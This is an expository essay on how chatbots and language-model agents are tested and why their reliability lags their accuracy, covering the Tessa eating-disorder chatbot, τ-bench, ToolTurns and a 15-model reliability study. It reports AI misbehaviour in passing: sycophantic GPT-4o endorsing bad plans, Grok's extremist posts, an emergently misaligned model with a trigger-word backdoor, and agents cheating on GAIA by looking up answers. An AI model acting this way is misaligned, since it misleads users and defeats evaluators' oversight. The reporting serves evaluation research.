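A developer who can read a rule knows how it will apply to future customers. If the rule charges a fee for ending any contract within 24 months, it will do so for every such contract it is applied to. Testing a language model on 500 cancellations shows only how it handled those 500. To expect the same behavior on the next cancellation, the developer has to assume that it resembles the tested ones in every way that affects the outcome, and nobody can tell what those ways are by reading the model's weights.

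The developers of a scripted chatbot can still be surprised by how it behaves, because predicting this also requires knowing what users will write. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) describes this problem with Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa led users through eight conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise, using replies the researchers had written in advance.

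In one conversation, Tessa asked a user to name things that made them feel good about themselves. The user replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The researchers knew beforehand that Tessa would reply this way, but they had not foreseen the user's message.

They found such problems by spending up to 60 hours over six months reading transcripts, which included 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They replaced most of the praise with neutral remarks and switched off keywords that caused trouble, such as "change the subject". They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onwards.

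That is a good result for a modest amount of work, though the team did not test whether the changes helped users. Some changes made a failure less embarrassing without solving it. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat." The scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back. The new version thanks the user for thinking about the question, which avoids praising the plan but does not address it. A language model would probably respond to the danger, but the researchers could not have checked its exact words in advance.

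### How far one change spreads

Readable rules also help developers foresee the effects of a change. If the telephone company edits one branch of its menu, callers in the other branches hear what they heard before. But an edit to a part that several branches share can affect all of them. In January 2020, Tessa's developers added a system-wide reminder for users who had not entered an ID. This broke the opt-out command, so people who typed STOP kept receiving messages.

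Large sets of rules can interact in many more ways. XCON, an expert system that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' orders, shows the problem, although it was not a conversational agent. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still worked well but was becoming harder to change. That many rules form about 19 million pairs. In most pairs, the rules never affect each other, but anyone who edits a rule has to know which other rules it interacts with. Digital developed a new rule language to give the system more structure.

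A language model uses the same weights for every reply, and its input always includes the whole system prompt. If the telephone company adds a sentence about cancellation fees to the prompt, the model also receives that sentence when a customer reports a fault. This probably makes no noticeable difference most of the time, but some changes in 2025 affected much more than they were meant to.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model rather than the model itself. The update, which was active for 16 hours, included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its other instructions,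 so it repeated the views in extremist posts.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and inclined to endorse whatever users said, including bad plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

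The effects of a change spread most widely in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selection of eight questions about unrelated subjects, the retrained model gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on security, so the code alone was not responsible.

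Betley's team also trained a version that behaved badly only when a certain trigger word appeared in the message, so anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

These cases don't show how often a change has distant effects, because companies edit prompts and update models all the time and harmless changes seldom make the news. The cases also differ in how surprising they were. Telling a model not to worry about causing offence, or rewarding it for pleasing users, at least suggests what kind of thing might go wrong, but training it on insecure code gives no obvious hint that it will talk about enslaving people. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

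A company can limit the damage by using ordinary code instead of the model for important decisions. If code calculates the leaving fee, an edit to the prompt cannot change the calculation, although it can still change what the agent tells the customer. After each update, the company has to retest everything the model does decide, including its handling of requests that the update was not supposed to affect.

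### When Tessa gained a language model

Adding a language model to a scripted agent, as apparently happened with Tessa, is a bigger change than editing a prompt. Researchers had earlier tested the scripted version in a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports that concerns about weight and shape fell modestly more among women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. The Tessa users' odds of remaining free of an eating disorder after six months were about twice as high. The trial found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

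The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, later offered Tessa to the public. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried it in May 2023. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline within a day.

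It is undisputed that the advice was not in the program the researchers had designed. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said that in 2022 Cass had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. He also said that this feature had produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines earlier in 2023.

The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA agreed to the feature. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change and the charity would have refused it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the contract.

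In an earlier complaint, in October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Rauws said this text came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the team that designed Tessa, denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, some of Tessa's bad advice did not come from a language model.

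The generative feature is the most likely source of Tessa's advice to Maxwell, but the evidence is indirect. After reading the exchange, Fitzsimmons-Craft told WMAR 2 News that the advice appeared to be AI-generated, and she suspected a bug or an added feature. Neither organisation has published logs showing which part of the program produced the reply.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based. This is partly true, since Tessa's own researchers called it a hybrid. It used a trained program to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, and this program once mistook "No, sorry" for a yes. But the article's main example, the reply about "great qualities", was a fixed line, and Chan and colleagues used the trained program to remedy it. Also, a program that only chooses between prewritten replies cannot give a calorie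 target unless someone wrote it into one of them.

The trial ended before Cass added the feature, so its results applied to a different program from the one Maxwell used. NEDA says it did not know about the change, and visitors to its website had no way of finding out.

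## How each generation has been tested

A randomised trial like Tessa's shows whether a chatbot helps its users, but few developers have the time or money to run one. Most evaluate conversations or single replies instead. They have chosen methods to suit the design of the agent they are testing, so each generation has its own kind of score.

### Walking every path

A tester can check every branch of a telephone menu against its written specification. If every menu offers five options and every call goes through six levels, the number of different calls is

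5⁶ = 15,625

At a minute each, all the test calls would take a person about 260 hours. A program that simulates one call per second would finish in less than four and a half hours, so the company could repeat the whole test after every change.

A seventh level, however, would raise the number of possible paths to 78,125, and if callers can go back a step, there is no limit, because they can do so as often as they like. Testers may then settle for trying every option at least once. If all callers hear the same six menus of five options, whatever they pressed before, five calls cover all 30 options. The tester presses 1 at every level in the first call, 2 at every level in the second, and so on. Those five calls would miss a fault that appears only when someone presses 3 for contracts and later 5 for a paper bill.

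Following each path through a menu or simple form shows whether it does what its designers specified, but not whether the menu offers what callers want. This method works less well for scripts that accept typed sentences, because a tester can trigger every rule in a script like ELIZA's but cannot try everything a person might type.

### Imitation contests

Chatbots with no particular task to complete had no such specification, and for many years their best-known test was the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. It followed Alan Turing's suggestion that a judge should converse by text with hidden people and machines and try to tell them apart. Most of the programs relied on scripts, including Mitsuku, which won five times.

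The Loebner Prize contest measured how well a program could pass for a person in a short chat, which is a poor guide to how useful the program is. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) describes the first contest, in which each participant kept to one topic. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, so its irrelevant replies seemed natural. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much. By that standard, a telephone company's agent would score better if it hesitated before stating the fee for leaving, even though hesitating wouldn't help the customer.

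### PARADISE

Researchers testing spoken systems for booking travel or checking timetables wanted to know which way of conducting the conversation was best. A system that confirms every detail makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. In 1997, Marilyn Walker and colleagues published PARADISE, a method that combines both effects in one score.

Task success is the agreement between the slot values the system recorded and the correct ones, corrected for chance. If P(A) is the share that agree and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance, then

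κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

A system that gets 85 per cent of the values right, when chance would give 25 per cent, has a κ of 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The overall score is

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ_i w_i × N(c_i)

where each c_i is a cost, such as the number of turns or of requests to repeat something. Because κ and the costs have different units, N converts each figure into its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The weights come from the users, who rate their satisfaction after each conversation. The researchers then fit a linear regression that predicts satisfaction from κ and the costs, and its coefficients serve as α and the w_i.

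Suppose the telephone company tries several systems, with an average κ of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.10) and an average length of 12 turns (standard deviation 4). Two of them compare as follows:

| System | κ | Turns | N(κ) | N(turns) | Score if α = 0.5, w = 0.3 | Score if α = 0.3, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Quick | 0.65 | 8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

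The careful system wins if callers mind mistakes more than delay, and the quick one wins if they are impatient.

PARADISE suits form-filling systems, because someone has to list the correct slot values for each test conversation. Its scores can't be compared between trials, because N depends on the systems in each trial. Callers also give their ratings straight after the conversation, so someone who hasn't noticed that their contract will end on the wrong date may be quite satisfied. If that happens often, satisfaction depends less on κ, and the regression gives task success too small a weight.

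### Held-out sentences and CheckList

Developers of intent-based systems can test the classifier without holding any conversations. As in the CLINC150 tests, they set aside some labelled sentences and count how many the trained classifier gets right. This measures how well it handles sentences like those it was trained on, but a classifier that scores well can still be poor at detecting requests that match none of its intents.

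An average score can also hide a consistent fault. Suppose 8 of 1,000 sentences set aside for testing contain a negation, such as "I don't want to end my contract". A classifier that ignores negation but gets everything else right will score 99.2 per cent, yet it will start a cancellation for every customer who says they don't want one.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues adapted a practice from ordinary software testing to find such faults. Their method, CheckList, has testers name the abilities a program needs, such as handling negation, and write three kinds of test for each:

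- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. A template with three ways to say no, three verbs and four nouns produces 36 versions of "I don't want to end my contract", none of which should start a cancellation.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the customer's name, and checks that the result stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "I've already signed with another company" should not lower the score for ending a contract.

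Ribeiro's team applied the method to language programs other than intent classifiers, including commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All three misjudged at least nine in ten sentences of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A Microsoft team that had already tested its own system extensively found new faults in a session of about five hours.

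CheckList finds only the failures that testers think to look for. Its failure rates also don't show how often users will encounter those failures, because a template can produce hundreds of sentences that nobody ever types.

### From word overlap to human ratings

The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s composed their own replies, so researchers had no label to check. They borrowed scores from machine translation, such as BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a stored one. These scores work tolerably for translations, because good translations of the same sentence tend to share words, but a remark in conversation can have many good replies that share none. If a customer asks when her contract ends and the stored reply is "On 30 November", the correct answer "It runs until the end of next month" shares no words with it, while the wrong answer "On 30 October" shares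 two out of three.

Chia-Wei Liu and colleagues tested these scores against people's judgements in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016). The scores correlated only weakly with those judgements for Twitter conversations, and not at all for conversations from a technical support forum.

Researchers therefore relied more on human raters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes how Google tested Meena, a neural chatbot, by asking raters whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. The final score is the average of the percentages of replies that met each criterion. The test included specificity because vague replies often make sense. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70 per cent for making sense. On the combined score, people got 86 per cent, Meena 79 and Mitsuku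 56.

This method suits open-ended chat with any kind of program, but it doesn't measure whether a reply is true. "You would pay $60 to leave" is sensible and specific even if the fee is $90.

### How τ-bench works

Language-model agents can change bookings and issue refunds, so testers can ignore the wording and look at what the agent did. *τ-bench*, the source of the pass^k measure, does this for an online shop and an airline. Yao and colleagues wrote 165 tasks for it, 115 for the shop and 50 for the airline. An airline task runs as follows:

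1. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document, along with 13 tools for reading and changing a database of customers, flights and bookings.
2. A second language model, the simulated user, receives a description of a customer that the agent cannot see. It includes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead.
3. The two models converse. At each step, the agent either writes to the customer or calls one tool. A customer might ask to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.
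4. When the conversation ends, ordinary software compares the database with the state it would be in after the correct actions. If the customer needed a particular fact, the software also checks that the agent's messages contain it.
5. The researchers repeat each task several times and calculate pass^k.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25 per cent, though these figures are now out of date.

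Checking the database doesn't require judging the quality of a reply, and it lets the agent reach the right result with any wording and usually in any order. But it misses most false statements that leave the database unchanged. When the right outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing also passes this check.

A pass rate also counts all failures equally, whether the agent makes a costly mistake or apologises and changes nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) searched the records of airline conversations for costly mistakes. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another, it moved all of a customer's flights to business class, although the customer wanted the return flights in economy.

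### Errors in the answer key

Comparing the final state with the answer key works only if the key is correct. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every τ-bench task and listed corrections for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other keys included charges for bags that should have been free or the use of the wrong gift card. In the shop set, one key required exchanging an item for the identical item.

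Also, 31 user instructions for the airline and 53 for the shop were too vague. For example, a simulated customer had to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the answer key accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors had limited airline scores to about 70 per cent. That is higher than the 52 per cent one might expect with 24 faulty tasks out of 50, because some of the errors were harmless. For example, one correction only removes flight searches and a calculation, which don't affect the database.

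They then tested three models on the original tasks and on the corrected ones:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the researchers fixed the answers and rewrote the vague instructions, so anyone who chose a model by the original scores might have picked the wrong one. Not all of the improvement comes from the fixed answers, because the rewritten instructions probably made the tasks easier.

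The same paper reports that failures cluster in steps that change something, such as a cancellation. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing step of this kind cut the odds of success by 87 to 96 per cent, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for steps that only look something up. The paper sensibly proposes having customers confirm changes. But the scoring partly guarantees the gap between the two kinds of step, since it compares databases and lookups don't change them.

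Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 tasks with errors. Accuracy rose substantially on the remaining 26, and nearly all the agents improved on predictability and safety. Within predictability, calibration improved most, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident when a faulty answer key gets it marked wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty keys do not explain most of the variation between runs.

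The best score is 83.1 per cent in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the 26 tasks, and 58.8 per cent in its *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers all 50. The lists date from different months of 2026 and may not include the same agents, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the errors. The smaller set may still contain errors. If 31 of the 50 instructions were too vague, removing 24 tasks leaves at least 7 vague ones, unless Princeton also used the rewritten versions.

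### Later versions

τ-bench has had two successors. τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom company with 114 tasks in which the customer also has tools. As *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, this resembles technical support, where the agent changes the account and the customer has to change something on the phone. It left the errors in the airline and shop tasks. τ³-bench, from March 2026, added banking tasks and spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* counts more than 75 repaired tasks in it, including some with constraints that no agent could have met.

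On 29 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on *τ²-Bench Airline* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models. It scored 79.9 per cent, more than twice GPT-4o's score in 2024, but the tasks, simulated customers and step limits may all have changed since then. OpenRouter keeps these conditions the same only for the models on its own list.

Other teams have copied the basic design. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, tests searching, booking, changing and cancelling across several kinds of service, again with simulated customers and a fixed dataset.

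### ToolTurns and model judges

Comparing databases works when each task has a known final state. Many requests are only for information, so someone has to decide whether the answer was good enough. Researchers often use a model as the judge, as in Hua's study of prompt templates.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark published in November, uses a model judge on a large scale. The benchmark has 2,620 problems and draws on 1,827 tools, such as sports data and travel services. Each problem starts with a request that lacks necessary details. In one, the user asks when the "big game" is. The simulated user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October, but reveals this only if the agent asks. The agent must get these details, choose from 48 functions and answer.

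The simulated user then asks two follow-up questions that depend on the conversation so far, whereas Laban's split instructions all belonged to one task. A program checks each of the simulated user's messages, and if it finds a fault, such as a repetition, the model rewrites the message. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten version 63 per cent of the time.

The judge decides whether each of the three answers fully met the user's need. It also scores the whole conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as consistency and efficiency. The table shows five of the nine models:

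| Model | First request | Second | Third | All three | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% | 0.646 |

The best model satisfied the user on all three requests in only two out of five conversations. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of the nine models but the second-lowest success rate, at 56.3 per cent of requests. It called few tools and wrote coherent answers, which earned it points for efficiency and consistency even when the user didn't get what they wanted. A company that compares agents by asking a model to rate their conversations could easily choose the wrong agent.

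The success scores also depend on the judge. Its verdicts agreed substantially, but far from perfectly, with people's (κ = 0.68, using the same chance-corrected measure as PARADISE). For the two follow-ups, the judge did not see what the tools had returned earlier in the conversation, so it could mark down an agent that correctly reused an earlier result. All nine models scored lower on the follow-ups, and Gholami and colleagues say they do not know how much of the drop is due to the judge not seeing those results.

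The tools are partly artificial too. If the benchmark has no stored result for a call, a language model generates one. ToolTurns therefore covers far more kinds of request than τ-bench, but it provides weaker evidence that an answer was right.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these scores applies to every generation. A menu can pass tests on all 15,625 paths, a classifier can label 97 per cent of sentences correctly, and a language-model agent can complete 80 per cent of its airline tasks, but these figures don't show which system would serve the telephone company's customers best. The Meena study compared a scripted chatbot with a neural one on the same scale, but only for casual conversation.

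*Comparative Analysis of Chatbot Systems* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) attempts a broader comparison. It reports hallucination rates of 0 per cent for Tidio, which it classes as rule-based, 8.9 per cent for IBM's Watson Assistant, 12.3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18.7 per cent for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence. A program that replies from a script has little opportunity to invent anything, and one that never answered would also score 0. The paper doesn't report what share of requests Tidio could handle. The source of the figures is also unclear, because the paper describes its own tests but cites several publications for GPT-4o's rate.

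A fair comparison could use a single task, such as ending a phone contract, and would need at least the following:

1. Every agent works with the same customer database, the same rules about fees and the same staff to take over difficult cases.
2. The developers of each agent get the same amount of time and the same sample of past messages, and none of them sees the test cases. Two or more teams build each design, because otherwise the result might only show which team was better.
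3. Participants receive an aim, not a sentence to type, since a menu cannot take a sentence. The aims come from a sample of real enquiries, including those that no designer planned for, such as keeping a voicemail greeting.
4. The testers score every conversation by its outcome. They check the final state of the database and the facts the customer received, and record each failure as open or silent. They also record how long the customer spent.
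5. Several people attempt each aim with each agent, so that the testers can separate differences between agents from differences between runs.

PARADISE already does part of this, since it compares different ways of handling the same task in conversation and counts things such as the turns and corrections each one needs. A company about to replace its agent could do much of the rest without a laboratory. For a few weeks, it could randomly assign each customer to the old or new agent, then check a sample of the contracts each agent ended.

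## Whether more capable models are more reliable

A company might wait for a better model instead of testing so thoroughly. Scores on tests such as τ-bench have risen greatly since 2024, and an agent that got everything right would have no reliability problems for testing to find.

### When success guarantees consistency

This argument is sound for a perfect model. If a model completes every task on every attempt, its outcomes never vary, no rewording makes it fail, and 100 per cent confidence is always accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and note that a perfectly accurate classifier is likewise perfectly fair, because it makes no errors that could affect one group more than another. But they call the argument "practically vacuous", since no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks.

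For outcome consistency, simple arithmetic shows how close is close enough. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. An agent with an average success rate of P therefore has

outcome consistency ≥ (2P − 1)²

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible chance that two identical requests end differently |
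|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 2% |

An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has to be consistent, but one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time may either fail on the same fifth of requests each time or have its failures spread over all of them.

Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an accuracy of 33.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 34.4 per cent for another model. When the researchers reworded the questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 24 per cent, while the other model's did not fall.

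Rabanser's team expects agents to stay well short of perfection because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. That matters less to the telephone company, because a new benchmark does not make ending a contract harder. An agent could become nearly perfect at ending contracts while failing most of the latest benchmark. But companies tend to give better agents more difficult work, which would bring the errors back.

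### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The larger models with more instruction training got more answers right, but they also attempted many questions that earlier models had avoided, and often got these wrong. None of the families had a range of easy questions that its models always answered correctly, so users could not find a set of tasks on which they could safely trust the models.

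Whether this makes a model less reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. The new model gives 30 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about opening hours probably isn't that harmful, but a wrong answer about a drug dose is.

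Those models are now obsolete, but later work supports the finding about avoidance. *AbstentionBench* found in 2025 that additional reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, however, blame the guessing on tests that reward it. If they are right, developers could reduce guessing without making their models less capable.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors, as well as 165 GAIA questions. The experiment had several parts:

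- The protocol called for five runs of every task. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which do not let users set it.
- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes.
- A program changed the format of the data and tools, for example by turning "14:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field.
- Another program made tool calls fail at random, mostly with timeouts and server errors.
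- After each task, the model rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the records and looked for violations, such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks.

Each robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability, the researchers used the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

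1 − average of (c − y)²

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide disastrous behaviour by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

An earlier version of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. As Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the old formula inflated the variation between K runs by a factor of K/(K − 1). With five runs, any task with mixed results scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. They now score 0.36 and 0.04, respectively.

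The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. Some had access to a file containing the correct answers, and others looked the answers up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The current results come from a version that closes these loopholes.

### What improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability, though the details vary a good deal. This table compares GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The τ-bench scores are from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

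| Measure | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

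Calibration improved clearly, both here and in recent models generally. Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. On τ-bench, all the models were overconfident. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were overconfident throughout, their calibration scores imply average stated confidence of about 88 and 91 per cent. In that case, stated confidence barely changed between the two models, and calibration improved because accuracy rose closer to it.

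Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA got 79.2 per cent right, but its discrimination score was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, discarding a model's least confident answers usually raised its accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For a telephone company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff, discrimination matters more than calibration.

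Compliance, the share of conversations without a violation, also improved clearly across the study. On τ-bench it ranged from about 35 per cent for the weakest agent to about 98 per cent for the best, judging by Princeton HAL's averages. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-5.5 scored lower on compliance than GPT-5.2, but the difference comes from a single conversation.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 on τ-bench means its violations had an average severity of 0.60, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average comes from only about five violations, so it could easily change with more conversations.

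### What stayed the same

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Consistency also rose very little on τ-bench. The published scores are consistent with three runs per task rather than five, if GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

Agents generally chose the same kinds of action in each run but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than the others, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

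Most models coped well with changed data formats and failed tool calls. The test of failed calls was mild, however. A program picked 20 per cent of calls to fail, but in the published procedure it then retried each one up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The share of calls on which the agent received an error was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about one call in 48. A telephone company whose billing system is down for an hour would put its agent through something much harder.

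Several models still had trouble with reworded prompts, mainly on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do no harm. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step depends on the results.

### How large the gap is

Reliability lags behind accuracy, but the two are strongly correlated. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, and ten extra points of accuracy go with about 0.026 of extra reliability.

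That slope looks shallow partly because the reliability scores start high. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of tasks but had a reliability of 0.69. The most reliable agent scored 0.87 and completed 74.6 per cent of tasks. Its shortfall from perfect reliability was 58 per cent smaller than the least accurate agent's, and its shortfall from perfect accuracy was 70 per cent smaller. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than the slope suggests.

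Some of the correlation also comes from how predictability is measured. An agent that always claims 100 per cent confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so it scores as more predictable whenever it gets more answers right, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

As models improve from very poor to very good, their outcome consistency may fall before it rises, so a trend line across all of them can look flat. On GAIA, the weakest agent got 12.9 per cent of questions right but scored 0.84 for consistency because it failed consistently. Two agents that got about a third right scored 0.58, and the four agents above 68 per cent scored 0.83 or 0.84. GPT-5.5 does not fit this pattern well, since it scored only 0.60 with 62.8 per cent of answers right.

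Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one set of surrounding software for each. A language model judged safety, and its mistakes could affect the compliance scores. They asked models for their confidence in only one way, because ordinary customers cannot see the models' internal probabilities.

Temperature settings may also have affected the comparison over time. Older models mostly ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models, which are mostly newer, ran at their providers' defaults. If those defaults make sampling more random, they cause some of the newer models' inconsistency. This effect may be small, given the earlier finding that software-repair agents varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures.

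### The cost of a stricter standard

A single success rate can also make an agent seem ready for longer tasks than it can dependably handle. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In May 2026 it estimated that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but about 3 hours at 80 per cent. These estimates are for software tasks, not conversations, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

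METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths. In one form, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

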